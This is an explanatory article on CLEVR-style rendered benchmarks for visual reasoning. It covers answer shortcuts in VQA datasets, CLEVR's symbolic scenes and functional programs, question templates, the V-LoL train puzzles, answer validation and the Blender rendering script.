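# Rendering symbolic scenes into images to test visual reasoning: CLEVR-style pipelines and what they can measure

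## Why researchers test visual reasoning with rendered scenes

A CLEVR-style pipeline is a program that generates a scene as a list of objects, renders the scene as an image with 3D software, and uses the same list to work out the correct answers to questions about the image. Researchers use these pipelines to test how well AI systems reason about what they see. The pipelines are named after the Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning dataset, which Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *CLEVR*.

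One image in the CLEVR paper shows a large brown cube at the back, a gray cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube at the front. Blender, a 3D modeling program, made the image from a symbolic scene, a machine-readable list of each object's shape, size, color, material and position on the ground. The image is paired with the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" CLEVR also stores this question as a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the list. The operations find the cylinder, collect everything behind it, keep only the cubes and report the color of the one that is left. This gives the answer "brown" without anyone having to look at the picture. A model under test gets the picture and the question but not the list. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly over the whole test set, which in CLEVR has 149,988 questions.

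A score like this can be hard to interpret even when the scene has only three objects. If a model answers "gray", it may have misidentified the cube's color, or it may have identified every color correctly and then reported the cylinder's. If it answers "brown", it is marked correct, but because both cubes are brown, it could have reached that answer without using the words "behind the cylinder". Researchers who worked with photographs had already run into both problems, and much of CLEVR's design is a response to them.

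### Right answers without looking

Visual question answering is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 everyday photographs, then collected ten answers to each question from other workers. They asked for questions that would stump a smart robot and that nobody could answer without the image.

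The second instruction did not work very well. The best neural network that Agrawal and colleagues tried scored 57.75%, only about seven points more than a version that never received the image, which scored 50.39%. People scored 40.81% without seeing the photographs and 83.30% when they could see them. The network probably guessed better than people without the image because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source and learned which answers tend to be right in this dataset, while people had only common sense. On questions beginning "How many", adding the image made the network's predictions slightly worse.

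*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) lists some of the regularities that make this possible. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those that began "How many". On questions that began "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" scored 87%. Part of the cause was that workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

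Johnson and colleagues compared the situation to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. (CLEVR is pronounced "clever" in the horse's honor.) In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to body language cues that his trainer gave without knowing it. Because Hans's answers were right, testing him on more sums of the same kind, with the trainer standing in the same place, would not have revealed this. A neural network can similarly rely on a shortcut, a regularity that lets it answer correctly without the reasoning the question is meant to require.

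Models can still often answer questions about an image without seeing it, as small networks could in 2015. Researchers now mostly test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, such as the chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models are far more capable, but they can also draw on far more knowledge when guessing. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five such models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks, with eight attempts per question. They discarded every question on which the models averaged above 50% without the image (80% for yes/no questions), which removed 40.7% of the pool.

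Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. That figure includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it probably overstates how much the models can answer from the text alone. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck explains much less well.

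Some of these cues are very specific. The depth questions in the CV-Bench benchmark ask which of two objects is closer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. A model that has learned this pattern can do well on those questions without any sense of depth.

### Wrong answers that explain nothing

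The other difficulty is telling why a model gets a question wrong. When Johnson and colleagues surveyed the field in 2016, many elaborate methods barely improved on simple baselines, and nobody could say whether the methods failed to recognize things, failed to reason about them, or lacked everyday knowledge. A free-form question about a photograph of a crowded kitchen tests all three at once.

Perception is the step from the pixels to the symbolic scene, which lists the objects present, their attributes and their positions. Reasoning is the step from the symbolic scene and the question to the answer. Suppose a question asks for the color of a brown cube, and a model answers "gray." If the model misidentified the cube's color as gray, it made a perception error. If it identified the colors correctly but gave the color of a gray cylinder instead, it made a reasoning error.

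Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, use a thought experiment to motivate separating reasoning from vision. A person who learned what was in a scene by touch, with their eyes closed, could still answer questions about it easily, so reasoning does not seem to depend on vision. They then built a system that separates the two. One set of neural networks turns the image into a table of objects, another network turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

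The line between perception and reasoning is partly a convention. Johnson and colleagues list recognizing spatial relationships as a perceptual ability and counting as a higher-level skill, but "behind" is also an operation in their question programs. Whether a mistake about "behind" counts as a perceptual error depends on whether the symbolic scene contains the relation itself or only the coordinates needed to compute it.

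A model can also fail by misreading the question. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) describes a chain of perception, language understanding and deduction, and the system of Yi and colleagues has a separate part for each. If errors are divided only into perception and reasoning, misreading the question counts as a reasoning error, because a perfect description of the scene would not prevent it.

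Both definitions describe the task, not how a model works internally. A vision-language model can make either kind of error even if it contains nothing like a list of objects.

### What CLEVR controls

CLEVR has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. Each image shows between three and ten objects. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colors, which makes 96 possible kinds of object. The objects are deliberately simple because if they are easy to recognize, more of the remaining errors should come from reasoning.

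Johnson and colleagues also required the information in each image to be "complete and exclusive". Complete means that the image contains everything needed to answer the question, and exclusive means that nothing outside the image, including common sense, improves the chance of answering correctly. Questions about photographs often fail the second requirement. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of "What color is the banana?", which anyone can answer with "yellow" without looking. CLEVR cubes have no usual color, and a network that saw only the questions got about one in eight color questions right, the rate expected from guessing among eight colors. The control is looser for some other types of question, such as counting.

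Goyal and colleagues tried to get the same control with photographs. For each question in the VQA dataset, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must then get at least one of the pair wrong. This helped, and the strongest model they tested, trained on the original data, fell from 60.36% to 54.22% on the balanced set. But for 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, sometimes because such photographs are rare (a banana that isn't yellow, for instance). A model that saw only the questions also still reached 43.01% after training on the balanced data. Goyal and colleagues note that they could make fine-grained edits to the content of clipart but not of real images. With rendering, a researcher can replace a brown cube with a blue one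 by changing the list of objects.

CLEVR is limited by its few shapes and colors. Johnson and colleagues say that accuracy on it is "not an end goal in itself", since a system built by hand around those shapes and colors might do well on CLEVR and be useless elsewhere. They meant it for diagnosis, alongside other datasets. Two years later, Yi and colleagues reached 99.8% with a system built around a table of objects and a fixed set of operations, which supports this caution.

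By 2018 there was therefore little left to test with the dataset, but researchers can still use the method by writing a new generator to isolate a new skill. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025), for example, compares systems on 2,000 small synthetic images with a single question, "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?", to keep clutter and accidental correlations from affecting the results.

### Forerunners

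Researchers had used artificial scenes for this purpose before CLEVR. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1972, moved objects in a simple scene on request, but Winograd had programmed its language rules by hand, and it became an early demonstration of how brittle such programs are. For their DAQUAR dataset, Malinowski and Fritz used eight templates to generate questions from the labels on indoor photographs. It had only 420 of these synthetic questions, and its 1,449 images were existing photographs whose contents nobody could rearrange. Agrawal and colleagues added 50,000 clipart scenes to their photographs so that others could study reasoning without the difficulty of real images, but people wrote the questions, with the usual biases. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced SHAPES, the earlier dataset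 most similar to CLEVR, to test a network that is assembled differently for each question. SHAPES pairs each of 244 yes/no questions with 64 images of simple colored shapes, for 15,616 combinations, but both the images and the questions lack variety. Andreas and colleagues regarded success on it as necessary but not sufficient for answering questions about images in general.

### Photographs, simulators and image generators

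Of the tests that resemble a CLEVR-style pipeline, GQA, a later dataset of questions about photographs, is the easiest to mistake for one. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, class both GQA and CLEVR as diagnostic tests for shortcuts. GQA's questions also come from a program that reads scene graphs, which are symbolic scenes with objects as nodes and relations as edges. But CLEVR's images are rendered from symbolic scenes, while GQA's scene graphs are people's descriptions of existing photographs, so they contain only what those people noticed and got right.

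Human annotation is often rough. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, points to the hand-drawn outlines in MS COCO, the photograph collection that Agrawal and colleagues used, where a crude polygon marks the shape of a dog. A renderer can supply the exact pixels. Errors in the answers do more damage. Yuan and colleagues examined 23,250 benchmark questions and found 695 that all twelve models they tried got wrong. A manual check showed that 27.8% of those 695 were faulty rather than hard.

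Interactive simulators such as Habitat, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR also use 3D graphics, but they set a different task. An agent has to move and act in an unfamiliar environment, and its actions determine what it sees next. It can fail because it planned badly or looked in the wrong room. In CLEVR, a model gets one fixed image and cannot change the viewpoint to see what is behind an object.

Image generators, which produce a picture from a written prompt, can make far more varied and lifelike scenes than CLEVR's, but the picture may not match the prompt. Someone who asks for a gray cylinder between two brown cubes has to check that the picture shows one, and the picture does not come with a list of coordinates. A CLEVR-style pipeline renders the picture from a list of the objects' properties and positions, so a researcher can change a single entry and know how the picture and the correct answers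 should change. For example, if the researcher changes the small cube at the front of the three-object scene from brown to red and renders it again, the correct answer to "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" is still "brown", but a model that ignores the words "behind the cylinder" might now answer "red".

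## Describing scenes, questions and answers in symbols

A program can work out that the cube behind the cylinder is brown only if each of these words is defined exactly in terms of the list of objects. "Brown" and "cube" are easy to define because the list stores each object's color and shape. "Behind" takes more work because the only spatial information in the list is each object's position.

### Objects and the relations between them

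The generator gives each object a random shape, size, material and color from CLEVR's short vocabulary. *CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide to the rendering code, describes a settings file that links each shape name to a 3D model and each color name to a mix of red, green and blue. The vocabulary is easy to change. For example, someone who wants orange cubes can add a line for orange to that file and another to the file that lists the words available for questions.

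Adding the relations between objects turns the symbolic scene into a scene graph. CLEVR has four spatial relations ("left", "right", "behind" and "in front") and also links objects that share an attribute, such as two metal ones. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to make spatial questions match everyday usage, because the meaning of these words depends on viewpoint and context as well as position. They settled for a simple geometric rule, in which one object is behind another if it is farther along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. The other three relations are defined in the same way.

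Suppose the camera points in the direction (−0.48, 0.64, −0.6). The third number is the vertical part, so the camera looks partly downward. Dropping that number and rescaling the other two to length 1 gives behind = (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn clockwise from there gives right = (0.8, 0.6). Now take a red cube at (1, 2) and a gray cylinder at (2, −1). The step from the cylinder to the cube is (1 − 2, 2 − (−1)) = (−1, 3). To find how far this step goes in each direction, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results:

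- behind: (−1)(−0.6) + (3)(0.8) = 3.0
- right: (−1)(0.8) + (3)(0.6) = 1.0

Both numbers are positive, so the cube is 3.0 units behind the cylinder and 1.0 unit to its right. Negative numbers would have meant "in front" and "left".

The rule orders all the objects in a scene from front to back and again from left to right. The placement code prevents ties by keeping a minimum gap in each direction. In a scene with ten objects, each of the 45 pairs therefore has both a front-back and a left-right relation. A person describing a photograph would mention only a few of these relations.

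CLEVR's rule for "behind" is also looser than ordinary usage. An object half a unit farther back than another and five units to the side counts as behind it, though most people would say it is beside it. People also use "behind the chair" to mean at the chair's back, wherever they happen to be standing. CLEVR avoids that ambiguity because cubes, spheres and cylinders have no front, but a dataset with furniture would need a rule for which meaning applies.

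Sometimes the left-right order under CLEVR's rule is the reverse of the order in the image. Suppose a sphere is 8 units away from the camera and 2.0 units to the right of its line of sight, and a cylinder is 12 units away and 2.5 units to the right. By CLEVR's rule, the cylinder is to the right of the sphere. Perspective makes distant objects appear closer to the middle of the image. An object's sideways position in the image is roughly proportional to its sideways distance divided by its distance from the camera, which is 0.25 for the sphere and 0.21 for the cylinder. The cylinder therefore appears slightly to the left of the sphere.

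A network trained on CLEVR can learn the rule from hundreds of thousands of examples, but a vision-language model that hasn't been trained on it must rely on the ordinary meaning of the words unless the prompt explains the rule. Some of that model's mistakes on spatial questions may come from interpreting the words differently than CLEVR does.

### Running a question as a program

CLEVR stores each question with a chain of operations that Johnson and colleagues call a functional program. The red cube and gray cylinder from the example above could also belong to a slightly larger scene. The last two columns give each object's position along the "behind" and "right" directions, calculated as before.

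| Object | Position | Along "behind" | Along "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gray metal cylinder | (2, −1) | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Small red rubber cube | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Large blue metal cube | (−3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Small green rubber sphere | (0, −2) | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Small brown metal cube | (4, −1) | −3.2 | 2.6 |

The question is "What color is the cube that is behind the cylinder and right of the sphere?" Its program has two branches that meet at an "and":

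```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, and(
    relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))),
    relate(right,  unique(filter_shape(sphere,   scene())))))))
```

The computer works from the inside out.

1. In the upper branch, `scene` returns all five objects and `filter_shape` keeps only the cylinder. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on.
2. `relate` returns everything behind the cylinder, meaning every object with a "behind" value above −2.0. These are the red cube, the blue cube and the sphere.
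3. The lower branch finds the sphere in the same way, then returns everything with a "right" value above −1.2. These are the cylinder, the red cube and the brown cube.
4. `and` keeps the objects that are in both sets, which leaves the red cube.
5. `filter_shape` confirms that it is a cube, `unique` confirms that it is the only one, and `query_color` returns "red".

Both conditions in the question are necessary. Two cubes are behind the cylinder and two are to the right of the sphere, but only the red cube meets both.

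CLEVR has 26 of these basic functions. Besides those in the example, there are functions that count the objects in a set, check whether a set is empty, merge two sets, look up other attributes, find objects that share an attribute with a given object, or compare two numbers or two attributes. Each function accepts and returns fixed data types, which limits how functions can be combined. For instance, `count` takes a set of objects and returns a whole number from 0 to 10.

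CLEVR has no function that returns the objects lacking a property, so it cannot express "How many things are not red?" No function takes a "yes" or "no" as input either, so a program cannot combine two yes/no answers into a third. A CLEVR score therefore does not measure how well a model handles negation.

Johnson and colleagues sort questions by the last function that runs, which in the example is `query_color`. This lets them report separate scores for counting, comparing and looking up attributes. This is harder with questions that people write freely, because someone first has to decide which skills each question requires.

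### From templates to questions

CLEVR's nearly one million questions come from 90 question families. Each family has one program with blanks and, on average, four ways of phrasing the question. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two phrasings for each family and paid online workers to rewrite them.

*CLEVR Question Generation*, the guide to the question code, gives an example that looks like this, with the blanks in capitals:

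```
What size is the SIZE2 COLOR2 MATERIAL2 SHAPE2 that is RELATION
the SIZE COLOR MATERIAL SHAPE?
```

The generator can leave any blank empty except the relation, and an empty shape becomes "thing". It also swaps in synonyms, such as "ball" for "sphere", and drops "that is" half the time. Each template can have constraints that rule out questions that can be answered from their wording alone. In this template, SIZE2 must stay empty, because otherwise the generator could produce "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" Another constraint prevents questions that compare a shape with itself, such as "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

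Even with SIZE2 empty, this template can be filled in 139,968 ways. The object at the end of the question has three options for size (small, large or empty), nine for color, three for material and four for shape, which makes 324 descriptions. The object at the start has 108, because its size is left empty. With four relations, the total is 324 × 108 × 4.

Most of these questions are useless for any given scene. In the five-object scene, "What size is the cube behind the cylinder?" has two possible answers, because the red cube is small and the blue cube is large. Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed. "What size is the sphere left of the cylinder?" has a clear answer, but the cylinder is irrelevant because there is only one sphere. They call this kind degenerate. *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017) lists other ways in which a grammatical question about a CLEVR image can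 be invalid, such as mentioning an object that isn't there or a relation that doesn't hold.

Johnson and colleagues use a depth-first search to fill in each template. The generator works on one part at a time, starting with the innermost part of the program, and checks each partial question against the scene. It drops any choice that fails the check, along with everything that could have followed from it. Otherwise, it continues toward a complete question before going back to try the alternatives. Filling in the blanks at random and discarding the bad questions would be far too slow, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blanks, and some templates have 19.

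In the five-object scene, only 54 of the 324 possible descriptions of the last object fit exactly one object ("gray thing" and "large cube" do, but "small cube" doesn't). The search can drop the other 270 immediately. Each has 108 × 4 = 432 possible continuations, so this first check removes 116,640 of the 139,968 combinations.

For some questions about whether an object exists, a version of the script that Justin Johnson posted on GitHub adds as many descriptions that match nothing in the scene as descriptions that match something. Otherwise, the answer would always be "yes". The script is less strict about degenerate questions than the paper suggests. When it adds a relation, up to a tenth of the options can be unnecessary relations, and it runs a final check for degenerate questions only on some templates.

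The last step evens out the answers within each family, to make it harder for a model to guess the answer from the phrasing. CLEVR's generator does this with rejection sampling, generating more questions than it needs and discarding some. The posted script counts the answers for each template. It rejects a new question if its answer is already more than 1.1 times as common as the second most common answer, or more than five times as common as the median answer. If a template had 111 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers, the script would reject another "yes".

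Balancing the answers works well for colors and for many yes/no questions. It works less well for counting, since few questions about scenes with three to ten objects have an answer like "eight". Johnson and colleagues only make the counting answers more even, which leaves a bias that a model can exploit without the image.

### Trains with a hidden rule

*V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) uses a pipeline similar to CLEVR's, but the model has to discover a rule by itself instead of answering a question that specifies what to work out. The task is based on a puzzle that Ryszard Michalski published in 1980, in which the goal is to find a rule that separates drawings of five eastbound trains from drawings of five westbound trains. The puzzle became a standard test in inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which programs learn logical rules from examples. V-LoL renders the trains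 in 3D. A model trains on images labeled "eastbound" or "westbound" and then has to label new ones.

The symbolic scene describes a train. The locomotive is always the same, and it usually pulls two to four cars. Each car has one of five colors, a short or long body, full walls or railings, and two or three axles. Its roof can be flat, barred, peaked, an empty frame or missing. The car carries up to three loads, all of the same kind. The six kinds include barrels and golden vases.

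An older symbolic version of the puzzle required a load shape even for an empty car. Two trains could look the same but have different descriptions, so a rule about load shapes could have given identical images opposite labels. Helff and colleagues fixed this by adding "none" as a load shape.

The label comes from a rule written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Users can write their own rules, and Helff and colleagues supply three. The rule they call Theory X dates from a competition in the 1990s. Under this rule, a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a car carrying a barrel is somewhere behind a car carrying a golden vase.

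The Prolog program checks each car in turn, starting from the front. The train is eastbound if the program finds a short, closed car, or a car carrying a golden vase with a barrel in some car behind it. Otherwise the train is westbound. For example, a train of three long cars with a golden vase in the first, nothing in the second and a barrel in the third is eastbound, and swapping the vase and the barrel makes it westbound. "Behind" here means farther from the locomotive, so unlike in CLEVR, moving the camera cannot change the answer.

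Under the numerical rule, a train is eastbound if it has a car whose position in the train, number of loads and number of axles are all equal. Because every car has two or three axles, this can only happen if the second car has two loads and two axles or the third car has three loads and three axles.

The complex rule makes a train eastbound if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It has a car whose position number is smaller than both its number of axles and its number of loads.
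- It has a short car and a long car of the same color, and the short car's position number is smaller than the long car's number of axles.
- It has three cars of different colors.

The complex rule is hard to learn in full, but its color condition alone identifies most eastbound trains with four cars. If all five colors are equally likely, 77% of four-car trains have at least three colors and are therefore eastbound. On a test set of four-car trains with equal numbers of each label, a model that only counted colors would label every westbound train correctly and score at least 88% overall.

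If all attribute values are equally likely, only about 20% of trains with three or four cars satisfy the numerical rule, so a model could score about 80% by always answering "westbound". To prevent this, V-LoL's generator also uses rejection sampling. It keeps generating symbolic trains, and discards extras of the more common label, until it has equal numbers of both. To get 1,000 trains for the numerical rule, it would have to generate about 2,500 and discard about 1,500. This takes little compute because the generator discards the extra trains before rendering any images.

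Users can also choose the distribution from which the generator samples attributes. The uniform distribution excludes only combinations that can't be drawn, such as three loads in a short car. The Michalski distribution, which Helff and colleagues use for most of their experiments, follows the conventions of the original drawings, where long cars are always rectangular and hexagonal or elliptical cars are always closed. Any train with a hexagonal or elliptical car therefore has a short, closed car, which makes it eastbound under Theory X.

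V-LoL's attribute list has color where Michalski's had car shape. If the conventions carry over in the same way, two of the five colors appear only on short, closed cars. A model could then label many trains correctly by detecting those two colors, without learning anything about length or roofs. Testing it on trains from the uniform distribution could reveal this shortcut, but new trains from the same distribution would not.

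### How many trains are possible

Helff and colleagues give inconsistent counts of possible trains. The main text gives 22,000 combinations for an image with one car, while the appendix gives 23.4 trillion possible trains with two to four cars. If each car has *n* variants, there are *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ such trains, nearly all of them with four cars. The appendix's total fits 2,200 variants per car, since 2,200⁴ is about 23.4 trillion. With 22,000 variants, the total would be about 234 quadrillion, so the main text probably has one zero too many.

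The source of the 2,200 figure is also unclear. Five colors, two kinds of wall, five roof options and two numbers of axles make 100 combinations. A long car can be empty or carry one, two or three loads of one of six kinds, which gives 19 options. A short car holds at most two loads, which gives 13. The total is 100 × (19 + 13) = 3,200 variants per car, or about 105 trillion trains. The figure would be exactly 2,200 if each length of car could carry only four kinds of load, as in Michalski's drawings, and short cars could be empty. Helff and colleagues don't show their calculation, so this is a guess. Their experiments don't depend on the exact number, since either count allows far more trains than the 1,000 images they usually train on.

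### Recomputing the answers

Errors in the answers would matter much more, because they would affect every model's score. A CLEVR-style generator keeps the symbolic scene for each image, so a second program can recompute every answer and compare it with the stored one.

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) uses a dataset of 9,000 questions about small synthetic images. Each 2D image shows colored shapes on a four-by-four grid. The questions cover seven kinds of task, including counting, comparing, and completing a pattern of colored tiles. A separate validator recomputed every answer from the stored scene description and found no mismatches. This check is impossible for ordinary photographs, because they have no complete description from which to compute the answers.

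Recomputing can catch a template that puts the wrong color into a question, a program that swaps left and right, or an answer attached to the wrong scene. The validator has to use its own code, because if it reuses the generator's function for "left", it will repeat any mistake in that function and report a match.

Even with independent code, the validator cannot detect errors outside the symbols. It does not process the image, so it cannot detect that the renderer drew a navy triangle in teal, or that a large cube hides a small sphere that the question asks about. It also uses the generator's definitions. Zhou's example questions use both "red" and "rust red", and comparing the names cannot show whether a viewer can tell the two shades apart. Two independent programs that both followed CLEVR's rule would both output "right" for the earlier example of the cylinder that is to the right of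 the sphere but appears to its left. A dataset can also pass the check perfectly even if 90% of its answers are "yes".

The human score of 92.6% on CLEVR gives some idea of how large these remaining problems could be. Johnson and colleagues gave 5,500 test questions to online workers and compared the majority answer from three workers with the stored one. Many of the mismatches were probably careless mistakes or miscounts, but some may have come from objects that were hard to see or from a different understanding of "behind". Separating these causes would require checking the images for those questions.

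## Turning a description into an image

The script that renders CLEVR's images also creates the symbolic scenes. It picks random positions for the objects and rejects any that break its rules, so it determines which arrangements can appear in the dataset.

### The script, step by step

The script opens a prepared Blender file that contains a ground plane, a camera and several lights. It then does the following for each image:

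```
shift the camera and each light by a small random amount
work out "behind" and "right" from the camera's direction
n = a random whole number from 3 to 10

PLACE:
repeat n times:
    pick a random size
    try up to 50 random positions and take the first one where
        the gap to every earlier object is at least 0.25, and
        the front-back and left-right distances to every
        earlier object are both at least 0.4
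    if none of the 50 works: delete all objects, go back to PLACE
    pick a random shape, color, material and rotation
    add the object

if any object has fewer than 200 visible pixels:
    delete all objects, go back to PLACE

render the image
write the scene file
```

The scene file is the symbolic scene, with each object's attributes and position. The script writes one after every image because Blender sometimes crashed at random during long runs. By default, it doesn't save the 3D scene as a Blender file, which can take up more than 5 MB, or about 500 GB for 100,000 scenes. The scene file doesn't record where the lights were, so the shadows will also change when someone changes one object and renders the scene again, unless they saved the Blender file or switched off the random shifts.

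*Measuring CLEVRness* (2022), which reuses this code to check scenes after moving objects around, lists several of its default settings. The code differs from the written descriptions on three points:

| Rule | In the code | In the written description |
|---|---|---|
| Visible pixels per object | At least 200 | At least 100 (the guide to the code) |
| Minimum distance of 0.25 | Between the objects' edges, treating each object as a circle on the ground | Between their centers (the guide) |
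| Margin of 0.4 | Along the ground | Between their centers in the image (the CLEVR paper) |

The second difference is probably loose wording. A large object has a radius of 0.7, so if 0.25 were the distance between centers, two large objects could mostly overlap. Johnson and colleagues say that no objects intersect, and the code ensures this by subtracting both radii from the distance between centers before comparing the result with 0.25.

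The third difference affects the images more. The margin applies on the ground, so perspective can still make two objects that satisfy it line up in the picture, and the nearer one may hide part of the other. The script therefore also needs the pixel check.

### What "metal" and "large" mean to the renderer

The renderer has no concept of metal or largeness. It gets both from the settings file that defines CLEVR's vocabulary, part of which looks like this:

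```
"sizes":     {"large": 0.7, "small": 0.35}
"materials": {"rubber": "Rubber", "metal": "MyMetal"}
"colors":    {"gray": [87, 87, 87], "red": [173, 35, 35], ...}
```

The script scales a standard model by a number for each size, so a large sphere has a radius of 0.7 units and a small one 0.35. A material is the name of a Blender file that describes how a surface reflects light. *CLEVR Image Generation* requires each material to have exactly one adjustable input, its color, so that every material works with every color. Three models and two materials are therefore enough to make all 96 kinds of object.

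"Large" refers to an object's size in the 3D scene, not in the picture. With Blender's standard lens, a small sphere in the corner nearest the camera and a large sphere in the farthest corner would both be about 33 pixels wide in an image of the default size. A model that judged size only by the number of pixels would confuse them, so it has to take distance into account to answer correctly.

Researchers still extend this vocabulary. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a Meta and Oxford study of models that both interpret and generate images, used the CLEVR renderer to make about one million scenes. It added five shapes (a cross, an ellipse, a pentagon, a rectangle and a triangle) and a medium size. It also describes its color set as expanded, but lists the same eight colors as CLEVR.

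The researchers used CLEVR scenes because these let them remove a concept completely. For example, they left every scene with a yellow object out of the image generation training data but kept those scenes in the image understanding training data, then asked the model to draw something yellow. Finding every yellow object in a collection of photographs would be much harder than searching the scene files of a CLEVR-style dataset.

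### Placing one object

*NeRF-VAE* (2021) gives the camera's usual position in CLEVR, before the small random shift, as (7.48, −6.50, 5.34). If the camera points at the middle of the scene, its direction along the ground is (−7.48, 6.50). Rescaling this to length 1 gives the "behind" direction, (−0.755, 0.656), and turning that a quarter turn clockwise gives the "right" direction, (0.656, 0.755).

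Suppose the script has already placed a large cylinder at (1.0, −1.0) and now has to place a small sphere. Their radii add up to 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05. The script draws both of the sphere's coordinates at random between −3 and 3. (The brown cube at (4, −1) in the earlier five-object example could therefore not occur in CLEVR.) Three attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Position | Gap to the cylinder | Distance behind it | Distance to its right | Result |
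|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, −0.4) | −0.05 | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.07 | −0.15 | 2.12 | Rejected |
| 3 | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.19 | 0.56 | 2.17 | Accepted |

In the first attempt, the centers are 1.0 unit apart, which is less than 1.05, so the objects would overlap.

In the second attempt, the step from the cylinder to the sphere is (1.5, 1.5), with a length of 2.12. Subtracting 1.05 leaves a gap of 1.07, which is more than enough. But the distance behind the cylinder is (1.5)(−0.755) + (1.5)(0.656) = −0.15, so the sphere would be only 0.15 units in front of it, and a viewer might reasonably say the two were side by side.

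The third position passes every check. If the scene had more objects, the sphere would have to pass the same checks against each one.

The margin excludes the closest cases, but some of the remaining relations are still not obvious. Near the middle of a default-size image, 0.4 units from left to right is about 13 pixels. The same distance from front to back is only about 6 pixels, because the camera's shallow angle foreshortens it. A question about "behind" can therefore depend on a difference of about 6 pixels in an image 240 pixels high.

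### How much of an object has to show

After placing all the objects, the script renders a quick version of the scene in which each object has its own flat color, and counts the pixels of each color. If any object has too few pixels, the script discards the whole arrangement.

This check allows a good deal of occlusion (one object hiding another), although *Measuring CLEVRness* describes it as ensuring that no object is occluded. How much it allows depends on the object's size and distance. With the standard lens and the default image size, a fully visible small sphere in the middle of the scene covers about 380 pixels, and a large one about 1,580. The small sphere can therefore be almost half hidden and still have 200 visible pixels, while the large one can be 87% hidden. A small sphere in the far corner covers only about 210 pixels even when fully visible, so the check rejects nearly any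 arrangement in which something stands in front of it.

The same threshold is looser in bigger images. The released CLEVR images are 480 by 320 pixels, rather than the script's default of 320 by 240, so each object covers about 2.25 times as many pixels. At that resolution, a small sphere in the middle of the image could be about 77% hidden and still pass with 200 visible pixels.

Someone who makes a new CLEVR-style dataset at a higher resolution and keeps the default threshold will therefore get more heavily hidden objects than they might expect. Several later generators avoid this problem by basing the threshold on the fraction of each object that is visible.

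The visibility check is necessary for questions about a single image because the stored answers also include objects hidden from view. *Time-Conditioned Generative Modeling of Object-Centric Representations for Video Decomposition and Prediction* (2023) deliberately removes the check because its model receives several frames and can infer an object hidden in one frame from the others. This inference becomes harder as the number of objects in a scene increases, because more of them are hidden.

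Checking visibility also takes time, since every failed arrangement requires a quick render. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a CLEVR-style generator with nine shapes and lets users choose whether to allow occlusion. According to its documentation, the visibility check can be slow when there are many objects, because the generator has to keep retrying.

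### Rendering and its cost

Blender renders CLEVR's images by tracing simulated light rays backward from the camera. Each ray passes through a pixel into the scene until it hits a surface, such as a red rubber cube. The renderer then sends it in a new random direction. Rubber scatters rays widely, while metal reflects most of them at close to the mirror angle. The ray may hit several more surfaces before it reaches a light or the renderer stops tracing it. The surfaces and lights it hits determine the color it contributes to the pixel.

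This method produces soft shadows and makes metal objects reflect their neighbors, but a single ray gives a very noisy estimate of a pixel's color. Blender therefore averages many rays, called samples. All the released CLEVR images were rendered with 512 samples per pixel. At the default size of 320 × 240 pixels, that is about 39 million rays per image, before counting bounces.

Rendering a default-size image took about 4 seconds on a Pascal Titan X, a high-end graphics card from 2016. At that rate, 100,000 images would take a little under five days on one card. The released images have twice as many pixels, so each one probably took about twice as long to render.

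Using fewer samples is the simplest way to save time. The noise in a pixel is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. *CLEVR Image Generation* recommends 64 samples for development work. This is an eighth of the full number, so rendering should take roughly an eighth of the time (about half a second per image), but the noise is about 2.8 (√8) times as strong.

The 4-second figure should be far too high for current hardware. Even at the time, the guide's author thought that someone who knew Blender better could drastically reduce it. Since then, graphics cards have gained dedicated ray-tracing circuits, and Blender has gained denoisers, which remove much of the grain from images rendered with few samples. The denoised image is partly a guess, though, so fine details are worth checking if the questions depend on them.

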